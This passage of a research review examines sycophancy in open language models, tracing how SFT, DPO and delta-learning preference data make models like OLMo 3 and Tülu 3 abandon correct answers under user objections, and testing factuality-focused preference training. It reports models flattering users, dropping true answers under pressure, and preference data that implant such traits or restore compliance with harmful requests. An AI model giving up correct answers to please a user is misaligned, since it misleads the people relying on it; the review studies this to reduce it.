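The collapse rates include conversations in which the model never gave the correct answer. The Instruct model did give the correct answer to 63 of the questions with a false presupposition, but later abandoned it on 53 of them. Only 20 of these 53 failures came within the first five turns, so a five-turn test would have missed the other 33.

The base model's apparently high resistance to stereotypes is an artefact. The model has no chat training, so Tang and colleagues used a special prompt to make it reply like an assistant, and it often got stuck repeating one reply. If that reply happened to be correct, the judge counted the repetition as holding firm. The base model's results therefore cannot show whether post-training made OLMo 3 more or less likely to yield.

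The OLMo results also can't safely be compared with those of the four commercial models, which collapsed on 65% to 97% of the false presuppositions by turn 25, because the commercial models received the whole conversation. Tang and colleagues gave the OLMo models, and the simulated user arguing with them, only the ten most recent turns to stay within OLMo's input limit. Late in the conversation, an OLMo model's input no longer included its original answer, which may have made that answer easier to abandon. But the input also no longer included the early pressure, so the net effect is unclear.

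The Instruct and Think models are the fairest comparison, because they share a base model, a size and a context limit. They did almost equally badly on false presuppositions, but Think gave in more often on stereotypes. This fits poorly with the idea that reasoning training makes a model less inclined to follow the user. However, the difference can't be attributed to a single cause, because Ettinger and colleagues gave each version its own data for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The Think data contain long reasoning traces, while the Instruct data put more weight on tool use and short replies. Running the same test on the published SFT and DPO checkpoints would separate the effects of each stage.

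All seven models in the study gave way less often on stereotypes than on false presuppositions. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers train models not to endorse stereotypes, but don't similarly train them to defend a fact against a persistent user. This explanation is plausible and fits the view that preference training mostly teaches what its pairs contain, but the study didn't test it. Part of the gap comes from knowledge, since the Instruct model at first rejected every stereotype but missed 37 of the false presuppositions. Without those 37, its collapse rate on false presuppositions is 84%, still far above the 44% for stereotypes.

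A lack of knowledge explains only some of the failures. When the Think model collapsed, its reasoning still contained the correct position in 57 of 88 false-presupposition cases and 55 of 62 stereotype cases. In these cases the model went wrong in choosing its reply, which preference pairs are meant to influence.

### Truthfulness scores by stage

Technical reports also give test scores for released models, although their standard tests don't include a user who pushes back. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) report TruthfulQA scores of 55.0 for their finished 8-billion-parameter model and 67.6 for the 70-billion one. Meta's own chat models, built from the same Llama base models with a different post-training recipe, scored nearly the same, at 55.1 and 66.8.

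The Tülu 3 developers' evaluation software could not run TruthfulQA on their largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. The model's score on PopQA, the test of obscure facts, hardly changed, from 55.7 after SFT to 55.4 after DPO and 55.5 at the end. Over the DPO stage, its AlpacaEval 2 score for chat quality rose from 30.4 to 49.8. DPO can evidently make answers much more appealing to a judge with little change in how many facts a model recalls, though recall improved at the DPO stage of OLMo 3 Instruct.

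Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, ran a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA on the checkpoints of two families:

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 38% | 45% | 47% | 45% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 41% | 50% | 49% | 48% |

SFT raised the scores by 7 and 9 points, whereas DPO changed them by +2 and −1. Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so both DPO changes could be noise. Yao and colleagues' score for Tülu 3 is lower than the one in the technical report because the two tests differ. Yao and colleagues counted how often the model's top choice was correct, while Lambert and colleagues measured the total probability the model gave to the true answers and included six worked examples in the prompt.

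The choice of preference data makes some difference. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied DPO to one SFT model, OLMo 2 1B, with five existing preference datasets. The SFT model scored 42.07 on TruthfulQA, and the DPO versions differed from it only slightly, ranging from 41.63 with a dataset of code preferences to 44.40 with the Tülu 3 data.

### What a flip rate measures

The results of pushback tests depend heavily on how the experimenter pushes. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed within five turns on 50% of false presuppositions when Tang and colleagues used their adaptive user, but on only 20% when they used an older test's fixed script.

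Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied this dependence in eleven commercial models over about 760,000 trials. They replayed each conversation with and without a single line of pushback, and measured the line's effect as the difference in answer changes between the two versions. The comparison is necessary because models also change their answers when nobody objects.

The main test used 240 short moral stories, and the model had to say whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. The user then either stated the opposite verdict or disputed the answer without offering another. For four of the models, these were the increases in flips, in percentage points:

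| Model | User is fairly confident of the opposite verdict | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

An experimenter could make either GPT-5 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 look like the more sycophantic model by choosing the wording of the pushback. Across ten models, different ways of stating an opposite opinion produced similar rankings (average correlation 0.82), as did different ways of disputing the answer (0.88), but the rankings from the two kinds of pushback were essentially uncorrelated (−0.01). The choice of benchmark can also change how a training stage appears to affect sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found that Tülu 3's DPO stage made the model less likely to drop correct answers but more likely to agree with users' opinions.

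The answer format also changes the ranking. When models had to answer yes or no, the correlation between the two kinds of pushback rose to 0.65. Some of this agreement was spurious, because pressure made the models lean towards "no". Huang and Zhang asked both "was the action wrong?" and "was the action acceptable?", so that "no" gave opposite verdicts on the two questions. When they counted only the questions where flipping meant answering "yes", the correlation fell to 0.34.

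An opposing opinion sways a model more on questions it already answers inconsistently. Huang and Zhang put each story to a model 21 times and took split answers to mean that the story lay near that model's decision boundary. A confident opposing opinion had an effect 39.7 points larger on these stories than on those with unanimous answers. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on the ten stories nearest the boundary, compared with 25.5 over the whole set. A benchmark with more borderline questions will therefore give a higher flip rate for the same model.

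Using the same questions before and after training does not fully solve this, because training can change how firmly a model holds each answer. Yao and colleagues measured firmness as a lead, the difference in log-probability between the model's own answer and the wrong answer the user suggests. The suggestion reduces the lead by an amount they call the push, and the model can adopt the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

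Suppose a base model has a lead of 2, which means odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of its own answer. A push of 3 from the user flips its answer. If post-training increases the lead to 6, the same push leaves the odds at about 20 to 1, and the model keeps its answer. Its flip rate has fallen, even though the user influences it as much as before. Across five model families, post-training multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, without a matching rise in accuracy. A larger lead makes a model less likely to accept corrections as well as bad suggestions.

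Firmness protected models much less against wrong suggestions once they had already answered. When a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B", came before the question, post-trained models adopted it on 12% to 52% of the questions they could answer correctly alone. When the same suggestion came in reply to the model's answer, they adopted it on 61% to 100%. At every level of firmness, post-trained models also gave way to a bare "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" more often than their base models did. DPO reduced this tendency in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

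Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, reached a different view of base models after testing 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. In most lineages, models already yielded to users before post-training, which then moved the average up or down. Differences between the tests could explain the conflict. Yao and colleagues challenged a model's own answers to multiple-choice questions, whereas Huang and Cai inserted a prewritten verdict on a moral story into the conversation and challenged that. A base model may abandon an inserted verdict more readily if it would not have given that verdict itself.

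Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where the right answer is known, to distinguish correcting a mistake from giving in to pressure. When presented with a confident opposite opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 51.1 points more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, largely because it often redid the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 16.5 points more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, and usually showed no new working.

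Two models with the same flip rate may flip on different questions. Huang and Cai tried to predict on which moral stories pressure would most shift the finished Tülu 3 8B's responses, after allowing for how it and its relatives behaved without pressure. Knowing how the model's own DPO checkpoint responded to pressure removed 85% of the remaining error, compared with 19% for another model trained from the same Llama base. This suggests that post-training largely determines which questions a model is vulnerable on, even when it barely changes the average. It is weaker evidence about DPO in particular, because the DPO checkpoint is only one training stage away from the finished model and would resemble it closely in any case.

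## Retraining experiments that trace sycophancy to the preference data

Comparing checkpoints can show that a model changed during its preference stage, but not why. To look for the cause, Blank and colleagues repeated the stage many times, keeping the prompts the same but changing the answers in the preference pairs. Their results are strong evidence that preference data can make a model more or less willing to abandon a correct answer.

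### The test and the official checkpoints

Blank and colleagues used 1,000 MMLU questions, drawn from the 1,032 (of 14,042) that all 49 models and checkpoints in the study answered correctly. The 11 objections include "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Try again." Some appeal to an authority, such as a textbook, but none gives an argument or names another option. The model must answer each objection with a single letter. Its yielding rate is the share of conversations in which it switches to a wrong answer, averaged over the 11 objections.

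In an appendix, Blank and colleagues also report results for six challenges that name a particular wrong option. This table shows the results for both kinds of challenge alongside Yang and colleagues' results on SycEval. Each figure is the percentage of correct first answers that the model gave up.

| Test | Model | After SFT | After DPO | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge names no option | OLMo 3 7B | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
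| Challenge names no option | Tülu 3 8B | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Challenge names a wrong option | OLMo 3 7B | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| Challenge names a wrong option | Tülu 3 8B | 71.4 | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

OLMo 3's rate of yielding to challenges that name no option more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed at that level through reinforcement learning, while Tülu 3's fell slightly. SycEval also finds an increase for OLMo 3 and a decrease for Tülu 3, so the two papers' results disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They differ mainly in the size of OLMo 3's increase, probably because they use different types of challenge. When the user names a wrong option, the SFT model already yields almost every time, so the rate has very little room to rise after DPO. The SFT model also yields at a high rate to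 SycEval's rebuttals, which can propose an answer and support it with reasons and citations.

In Huang and Cai's test on moral stories, OLMo 3 7B became much more likely to yield long before SFT, when its developers added instruction-style data late in pretraining. Before that data was added, an opposing opinion raised the probability that the model would flip its answer by 24 percentage points. Within 2,000 training steps, the increase was 59 points. Post-training for the Instruct model then reduced this effect. DPO therefore increased one form of yielding, giving up easy factual answers when the user merely objects, but did not create OLMo 3's general tendency to yield.

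### Delta learning

Two Qwen models, one stronger than the other, wrote half of OLMo 3's DPO data through a method called delta learning. The developers treat the stronger model's answer as chosen and the weaker model's as rejected. Nobody has to grade the answers, because the developers assume that the stronger model's is usually better. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, proposed that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if both are worse than what it already writes.

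In one of their experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially used an average of 5.9 bold headings per reply. SFT on replies with three headings lowered this to 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. With the labels swapped, the average fell to 1.1. DPO moved the model in the direction from the rejected answer to the chosen one, and far past the chosen answer.

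The method is attractive because it works well on ordinary benchmarks without large models to write the answers or GPT-4o to grade them. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint to prefer answers from a model with 3 billion parameters to answers from one with 1.5 billion, and the result matched the official Tülu 3's average score across 11 benchmarks.

If the two teachers also differ in how easily they give way, the student might learn that difference too. Suppose the chosen teacher, C, and the rejected teacher, R, each write one answer to a prompt. Someone who sees the two answers, a and b, has to guess which teacher wrote which. The probability that C wrote a is

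σ( ln[ p_C(a) / p_R(a) ] − ln[ p_C(b) / p_R(b) ] )

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that each teacher gives to an answer. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, so the reward that best explains the labels is ln[ p_C(y) / p_R(y) ]. An answer earns a high reward if it is much more typical of the chosen teacher than of the rejected one. DPO fits its implicit reward to the same labels.

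Blank and colleagues then simplify the calculation by replacing the probabilities of a whole answer with the two teachers' yielding rates, s_C and s_R. They use ln(s_C / s_R) to predict how often the student will yield. For OLMo 3, the chosen teacher, Qwen3-32B, yields in 13.6% of conversations, and the rejected teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, in 0.6%. The ratio before rounding is 22.5, which gives a score of about 3.1, so DPO should encourage yielding. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels would give −3.1, and teachers with equal rates would score 0.

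The shortcut is large because the training pairs contain almost no conversations in which a user objects. They include no examples of the teachers giving in to an objection, so the student would have to learn this tendency from other features of the teachers' answers, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

### Changing the teachers

Blank and colleagues had nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families write new answers to OLMo 3's delta-learning prompts. They then trained 15 new students from OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint, using different pairs of these models as teachers. The checkpoint itself yields 12.5% of the time. The table shows a selection of these pairs alongside the original pair, with the teachers' own yielding rates in brackets.

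| Chosen teacher | Rejected teacher | Log-ratio | Student's yielding rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | +3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | +2.2 | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | +0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | +0.5 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | +0.2 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
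| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | −0.6 | 5.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' yielding rates (R² = 0.76). The most convincing comparison is between the top and bottom rows, which differ only in their labels. The student yielded 38.1% of the time when Qwen3-32B's answers were the chosen ones (the paper's main text gives 35%) and 0.6% of the time when the labels were reversed.

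This also weakens one of Yang and colleagues' reasons for blaming SFT, which is that OLMo 3 saw, by their calculation, about 17 times as many examples during SFT as during DPO. The much smaller DPO stage could still either triple the yielding rate or bring it close to zero.

Several students yielded far more often than either of their teachers. Qwen3-14B yielded in 5.3% of conversations, but the student trained to prefer its answers to Qwen3-0.6B's yielded in 36.5%. Imitation alone would not produce this. DPO seems to have overshot the chosen answers, as it did with bold headings.

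The student with reversed labels scored 39.3% on the full MMLU test, compared with 56.3% for the SFT checkpoint. Part of the drop is an artefact, because its long replies often reached the test's length limit before giving an answer letter. Excluding replies without a letter, its accuracy was about 50%, against 57% for the SFT checkpoint. It also still gave in to the user in 81.7% of conversations when the user named a wrong option.

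Its teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, has the same weakness. It almost never changes its answer when the user merely objects, but it gives in 59.1% of the time when the user names a wrong option, slightly more often than Qwen3-32B (54.0%). The 22.5-fold difference between these two teachers therefore appears only when the user objects without naming an option.

It's also unclear whether the students pick up their teachers' sycophancy or something else that comes with a more capable teacher, because the larger Qwen and Llama models mostly yield more often. One could predict that a student will yield more than the SFT checkpoint whenever its chosen teacher is the more sycophantic of the two. Across all 16 students, including the one with the original pair, this prediction is right 14 times. Predicting an increase whenever the chosen teacher is the larger model is also right 14 times.

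Each rule fails on a different pair of models. In the OLMo 2 family, the smaller model is more sycophantic, and training a model to prefer its answers raised yielding, which supports the explanation by Blank and colleagues. Qwen3's 14B model is slightly less sycophantic than the 4B model, but training a model to prefer the 14B model's answers still raised yielding a great deal.

Blank and colleagues advise developers to use chosen and rejected teachers with similar sycophancy rates, or to have a judge select answers from a large pool of models. The Qwen 4B and 14B models have similar rates, but the student trained to prefer the 14B model's answers still yielded about twice as often as the SFT checkpoint. The advice about judges has more support. DPO on the half of OLMo 3's data that GPT-4.1 judged gave a yielding rate of 21.1%, compared with 38.1% for the delta-learning half, though the model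 trained on the judged half still yielded more often than it had after SFT.

### The same experiment on Tülu 3

Tülu 3's developers had GPT-4o choose among answers from many models, and Tülu 3 yielded less often after its DPO stage. Blank and colleagues started from its SFT checkpoint and kept the Tülu prompts, but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. The new model yielded in 27.0% of conversations, against 7.0% for the official DPO checkpoint. Training the same SFT checkpoint on OLMo 3's full DPO dataset gave 28.6%. Different preference pairs moved the same SFT model in opposite directions, as expected from the DPO loss.

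But this result, too, holds only for challenges that don't name an answer option. When the user named a wrong one, the retrained Tülu models gave in less often than their SFT checkpoint (59.7% and 60.8%, compared with 71.4%). The choice of challenges therefore changes whether delta learning appears to make Tülu 3 more or less sycophantic, although Blank and colleagues say it does not affect their findings because the ranking of models stays mostly the same.

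This may also explain why SmolLM3 appears to be a counterexample. Its preference data include a section written by the same two Qwen models, yet Yang and colleagues found that it yielded less on SycEval after the preference stage. SycEval's rebuttals are much more forceful than a bare "Are you sure?", and Blank and colleagues did not run their own test on SmolLM3.

All the students have 7 or 8 billion parameters and come from just two training pipelines. Each pair of teachers produced one student, so the stated uncertainty of about one percentage point leaves out any variation between training runs. The test uses only easy multiple-choice questions, and the model has to answer the user's objection with a letter, so it cannot explain why it was right. Larger models in open conversation might behave differently.

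### How much the rejected answers matter

To test whether the rejected answers are necessary, Blank and colleagues ran more SFT on OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint, using only the chosen answers. Yielding rose from 12.5% to 21.3%, a little under half of the increase from DPO. Imitating the chosen answers is therefore enough to increase yielding, and adding the rejected answers makes the effect much stronger. The exact contribution of each is uncertain because the SFT run's learning rate was five times the DPO run's.

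They then trained the same checkpoint with six other objectives that use both good and bad answers:

| Objective | Yielding rate | Second replies without a readable letter |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (official checkpoint) | 31.6% | 6% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% | 11% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 14% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 7% |
| IPO | 42.4% | 27% |
| ORPO | 44.1% | 0% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% | 49% |

All six methods produced at least as much yielding as DPO. ORPO and SimPO have no reference model, so DPO's reference model cannot be the cause of the problem. The figure for APO-Down is less reliable than the others because about half of that model's second replies contained no readable answer.

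### Looking for the pairs responsible

If a small group of preference pairs taught the model to give way, developers could delete them. Blank and colleagues first looked for obvious examples, which could only be among the 10,000 multi-turn pairs. They searched those pairs for phrases that correct the assistant and found 257 candidates, 11 of which a language model judged to be about facts. In those 11, the user typically asked the model to add something it had missed, and both the chosen and the rejected answer did so. None showed a model abandoning a correct answer.

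They next tried a method from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, which looks for influential pairs through a model's internal states. It works in three steps:

1. Compare the average internal states of the SFT and DPO models on the test questions. The difference is a direction that represents the change in behaviour.
2. For each preference pair, calculate the difference between the SFT model's internal states on the chosen answer and on the rejected one.
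3. Rank the pairs by how closely their differences match the direction from step 1, remove the top of the list and train again.

Goodfire developed this method on OLMo 2 7B, which had learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing 30,000 preference pairs eliminated 63% of that behaviour. Removing 60,000 pairs made little difference to OLMo 3's yielding.

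A third method, logit-linear selection, comes from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. It gives a model a system prompt that describes a trait and measures how much this raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Blank and colleagues used a prompt about yielding to social pressure and trained on the 25,000 delta-learning pairs with the highest scores. The students yielded at most 3 points more often than students trained on 25,000 random pairs. With OLMo 3's own training settings, the two groups did not differ. The method worked on Tulu 2.5, an older preference dataset. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also used it on that dataset to train sycophancy into several student models.

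Finally, they trained on random samples of the delta-learning pairs. The yielding rate was 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 17.9% with 20,000, 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000. It takes about 75,000 pairs to match the official DPO checkpoint. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is diffuse, with each pair contributing a little.

The sample-size results are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem. A random 10,000 of the 125,000 pairs would contain about 8% of any given subset, and a random 75,000 would contain about 60%. Yielding would therefore rise with sample size even if only a few thousand pairs caused it. The results do show that deleting pairs at random would be a very inefficient remedy.

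The failed filtering is better evidence, but its strength depends on how well the methods rank the pairs. A poor ranking would leave most of the harmful pairs in place, and the result would look the same as if the signal were spread across many pairs. *Concept Influence* (2026) shows that probe-based attribution is only a first-order approximation of a more complete way to trace behaviour to data.

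Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, ran into a similar problem with the SFT data for OLMo 3's Think model. They first tested filtering where the cause was known, using a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. After training on this mixture, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a probe ranked as most harmful cut this to 2.7%. Using a language-model judge's ranking instead cut it to zero, which shows that filtering can work when the cause is concentrated in part of the data.

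In a small-scale version of OLMo 3's SFT stage, however, removing the top 10% or 25% of examples was mostly no better than removing random ones for habits such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. Refusing harmful requests was the main exception. Many of the habits also appeared after training only on coding problems. Rosser and Lee think the model had already learned them before SFT as part of an assistant-like character, which almost any chat training brings out.

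Their explanation fits Huang and Cai's finding that OLMo 3 was already yielding before post-training. It cannot fully explain the effect of DPO, because reversing the labels on the same pairs almost eliminated yielding to bare objections. The pairs must therefore contain some information that pushes the model towards or away from yielding. The two explanations are compatible if the model already has the tendency and many small differences between its teachers strengthen or weaken it. Lecture notes from MIT describe such a mechanism, in which weak correlations across a dataset add up and amplify something the model has already learned.

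In the best-known example of hidden transfer, from *Subliminal Learning*, a teacher model with a favourite animal writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on the numbers comes to like the same animal. This fails when the teacher and student have different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) confirmed the failure between Qwen and OLMo models in both directions, using cats, dogs and tigers. Blank and colleagues, in contrast, used Qwen teachers with OLMo or Llama-based students. They did not identify what their students learned, but it must be something that different models represent in similar ways, such as style or thoroughness.

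### Whether preference data reward agreement

A simpler theory is that people like to be agreed with, so preference data reward agreement directly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this would make a model more sycophantic. Their analysis starts from the same ideal solution as DPO, in which a higher reward gives an answer more weight. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief with probability p. If the average weight is A for agreeing answers and C for correcting ones, training changes that probability by

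p(1 − p)(A − C) / ( pA + (1 − p)C )

The model becomes more sycophantic whenever A is larger than C. If A is twice C, a model that agreed 20% of the time will agree 33% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only about 2% of the time. The increase in percentage points is therefore small for a model that already assigns high probability to the correct answer.

Shapira and colleagues then ask which human choices would give agreeing answers a higher average reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this depends on the average log-odds that people prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, not on which kind wins more often. Suppose that in nine out of ten comparisons people prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, but in the tenth it repeats a blatant falsehood and they prefer it only 1% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds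 are about −0.1, so the reward slightly favours correction.

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of questions in which the user held a false belief, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the rest. This supports the mechanism, but the correcting answers had the higher average reward on most questions. The study did not test DPO.

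Blank and colleagues checked whether the theory could explain OLMo 3. Claude Sonnet 5 read all of its roughly 260,000 preference pairs and judged whether the user expressed a belief, whether the belief was true, and how strongly each answer endorsed it. The useful cases are those in which one answer agreed with the user and the other did not:

| User's belief | Number of such pairs | Agreeing answer was the chosen one |
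|---|---|---|
| True | 1,481 | 87.3% |
| Unverifiable | 822 | 49.6% |
| False | 3,761 | 10.6% |

These data favour agreement when the user is right and correction when the user is wrong. According to Shapira and colleagues' theory, training on them should have made OLMo 3 less likely to endorse false beliefs. But the model yielded to objections more often, so that increase must have another cause. The theory could still hold for data labelled by people, since people did not choose between the answers in OLMo 3's pairs.

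Agreeableness and yielding also seem to be partly separate in the model itself. Blank and colleagues gave OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint a system prompt saying that it was extremely sycophantic and always agreed with the user, and its yielding rate rose by only 0.8 points. A prompt telling it to yield to social pressure raised the rate by 16 points.

Yang and colleagues extracted a direction in the model's internal states from questions about opinions, and used it to find a slight lean towards sycophancy in the chosen answers. The average lean was almost the same for OLMo 3 (0.020) and Tülu 3 (0.021), but DPO made OLMo 3 give up more of its correct answers and Tülu 3 give up fewer.

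## Experiments that reward the more accurate answer

In ordinary preference data, the chosen answer is the one judged better overall, and accuracy is only part of that judgement. Several research groups have instead built preference pairs in which the chosen answer contains fewer false statements than the rejected one. Their experiments cover falsehoods that a model introduces on its own, such as a wrong birthplace in a biography, and do not include users who argue with the model.

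The main obstacle is the time it takes to rank answers by hand. A professional fact-checker takes about nine minutes to check one model-written biography, and training requires thousands of answers. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) scored the answers automatically instead.

### Scoring answers without human checkers

Tian and colleagues tried two ways to score an answer's accuracy, one using a reference text and the other using only a model's confidence. In both, GPT-3.5 first splits the answer into separate claims.

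The reference-based score is FActScore, computed against Wikipedia. A small Llama model, fine-tuned for fact-checking, checks whether the relevant article supports each claim.

The confidence-based score needs no article:

1. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"
2. Llama-1 7B answers the question 20 times.
3. A program groups the matching answers. The share in the largest group is the claim's score.
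4. The average over all claims is the answer's score.

This works to the extent that models answer more consistently when they know something. But the score depends only on the size of the largest group of matching answers, whether or not those answers agree with the original claim. If a biography calls Yo-Yo Ma a flautist and the model, asked what he plays, replies "the cello" 18 times out of 20, the false claim scores 90%. The score is therefore a better measure of how well the model knows a claim's subject than of whether the claim is true. It still favours answers that stick to subjects the model knows well.

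Tian and colleagues built the pairs from answers generated by Llama-1 7B: ten short biographies of each of 296 people, and six answers to each of six questions about each of 150 medical conditions. They compared each pair of answers to the same prompt, marked the higher-scoring one as chosen and dropped ties, which left at most 13,320 pairs for biographies and 13,500 for medicine. They ran SFT on all of the answers, then DPO on the pairs, and tested the models on 59 other people and 50 other conditions.

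These are the results for Llama-2 7B, with the average number of true and false statements per answer:

| Training | Biographies: true / false | Share true | Medical: true / false | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| SFT, then DPO ranked by confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |
| SFT, then DPO ranked by FActScore | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
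| Meta's own chat model | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |

Ranking by FActScore gave the best result, with more true statements and fewer false ones in both subjects. Ranking by confidence also removed many false statements, but it slightly reduced the number of true ones. Ranking by confidence was less reliable in medicine, where Llama-1 7B's false statements per answer rose from 6.3 to 6.9, although the share of statements that were true rose by about one percentage point.

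A model trained on FActScore might learn to score higher without becoming more accurate, so Tian and colleagues had people count the errors in Llama-1's answers. These counts confirmed that DPO improved accuracy, from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% on medical questions. However, FActScore overstated the medical gain, putting it at 27 percentage points rather than 18.

The method also improved Llama-2-Chat, a finished chat model, though by less. DPO with FActScore rankings raised its share of true statements from 74.8% to 83.1% in biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% in medicine.

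The experiment does not show how much of this requires DPO, because the SFT model was trained to imitate all the sampled answers, good and bad, and no model was trained to imitate only the best ones. The labels are also crude, because they mark a whole biography as chosen even if it contains two errors. Mask-DPO, a later method, uses finer labels within each answer.

### When more accurate examples make a model less accurate

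The same model wrote both answers in each of these pairs. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that taking the chosen answer from a more accurate writer can make the trained model much less accurate.

Their pilot experiment also used biographies, with 500 people for training and 183 for testing. They gave the pretrained Llama-2 7B a retrieval system, which finds relevant passages for the model to read before it writes. Retrieval raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. They then used biographies written with and without retrieval as training data for a model that had to work from memory:

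| Model | Chosen or imitated biographies | Rejected biographies | FActScore | True / false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no retrieval | – | – | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with retrieval | – | – | 55.4 | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| SFT | Written without retrieval | – | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT | Written with retrieval | – | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO | The model's own, higher FActScore | The model's own, lower FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
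| DPO | Written with retrieval | Written without retrieval | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

DPO on the model's own ranked biographies raised the score by 3.7 points over the matching SFT model. DPO lowered the score by 12.2 points when the chosen answers were biographies written with retrieval, even though those were much more accurate than anything the model could write from memory.

Lin and colleagues think the likely reason is that the retrieval-written biographies contain facts the model doesn't know. A biography of an obscure chemist might give the year she took up a professorship. Training on it can teach the model that a good biography includes such a date, but one example is a poor way to teach it the date. When the model later writes about someone else, it supplies a date even if it doesn't know one. Training it to prefer the better of its own biographies avoids this, because the better one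 mostly contains facts the model already knew.

The SFT results support this explanation, since imitating the retrieval-written biographies also reduced accuracy, though only by 2.2 points. But in the failed DPO run, one system also wrote every chosen answer and another wrote every rejected one, so the model could learn any difference between the two. Blank and colleagues found the same weakness in data from fixed pairs of teachers. The pilot can't separate the effect of unfamiliar facts from the effect of having two writers. Simple imitation of length is an unlikely cause, because the biographies written with retrieval contained slightly fewer statements than those written without it (34.5 against 36.4), while the trained model's contained 47.6.

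### Accuracy in general chat training

A developer can't rank every answer by FActScore alone, since many prompts ask for a story or advice. The full FLAME method therefore treats factual prompts separately, and it changes both training stages. Lin and colleagues tested it on Llama-2 70B, starting from 3,200 prompts with human-written answers.

For SFT, a model first classifies each prompt by whether it needs a factual answer. The training data keep the human answers for prompts that don't. For the rest, the pretrained model writes the answers after seeing five similar prompts with human answers as a guide to format. This keeps unfamiliar facts out of the examples.

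For DPO, the SFT model writes four answers to each prompt and grades how well each follows the instructions. The best and worst answers form a helpfulness pair. If the prompt is factual, a second scorer splits the same answers into claims and checks them against retrieved text. The most and least accurate answers then form an extra pair, unless their helpfulness grades differ by more than half a point. This rule keeps the labels in factual pairs from depending on helpfulness.

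The table shows what each change contributed. "AlpacaEval factual" means the 241 AlpacaEval prompts that called for factual answers.

| SFT answers to factual prompts | DPO pairs | Biographies: FActScore | Biographies: true / false | AlpacaEval factual: FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Human | Helpfulness | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 41.6 |
| Human | Factual | 47.1 | 19.8 / 23.9 | 48.2 |
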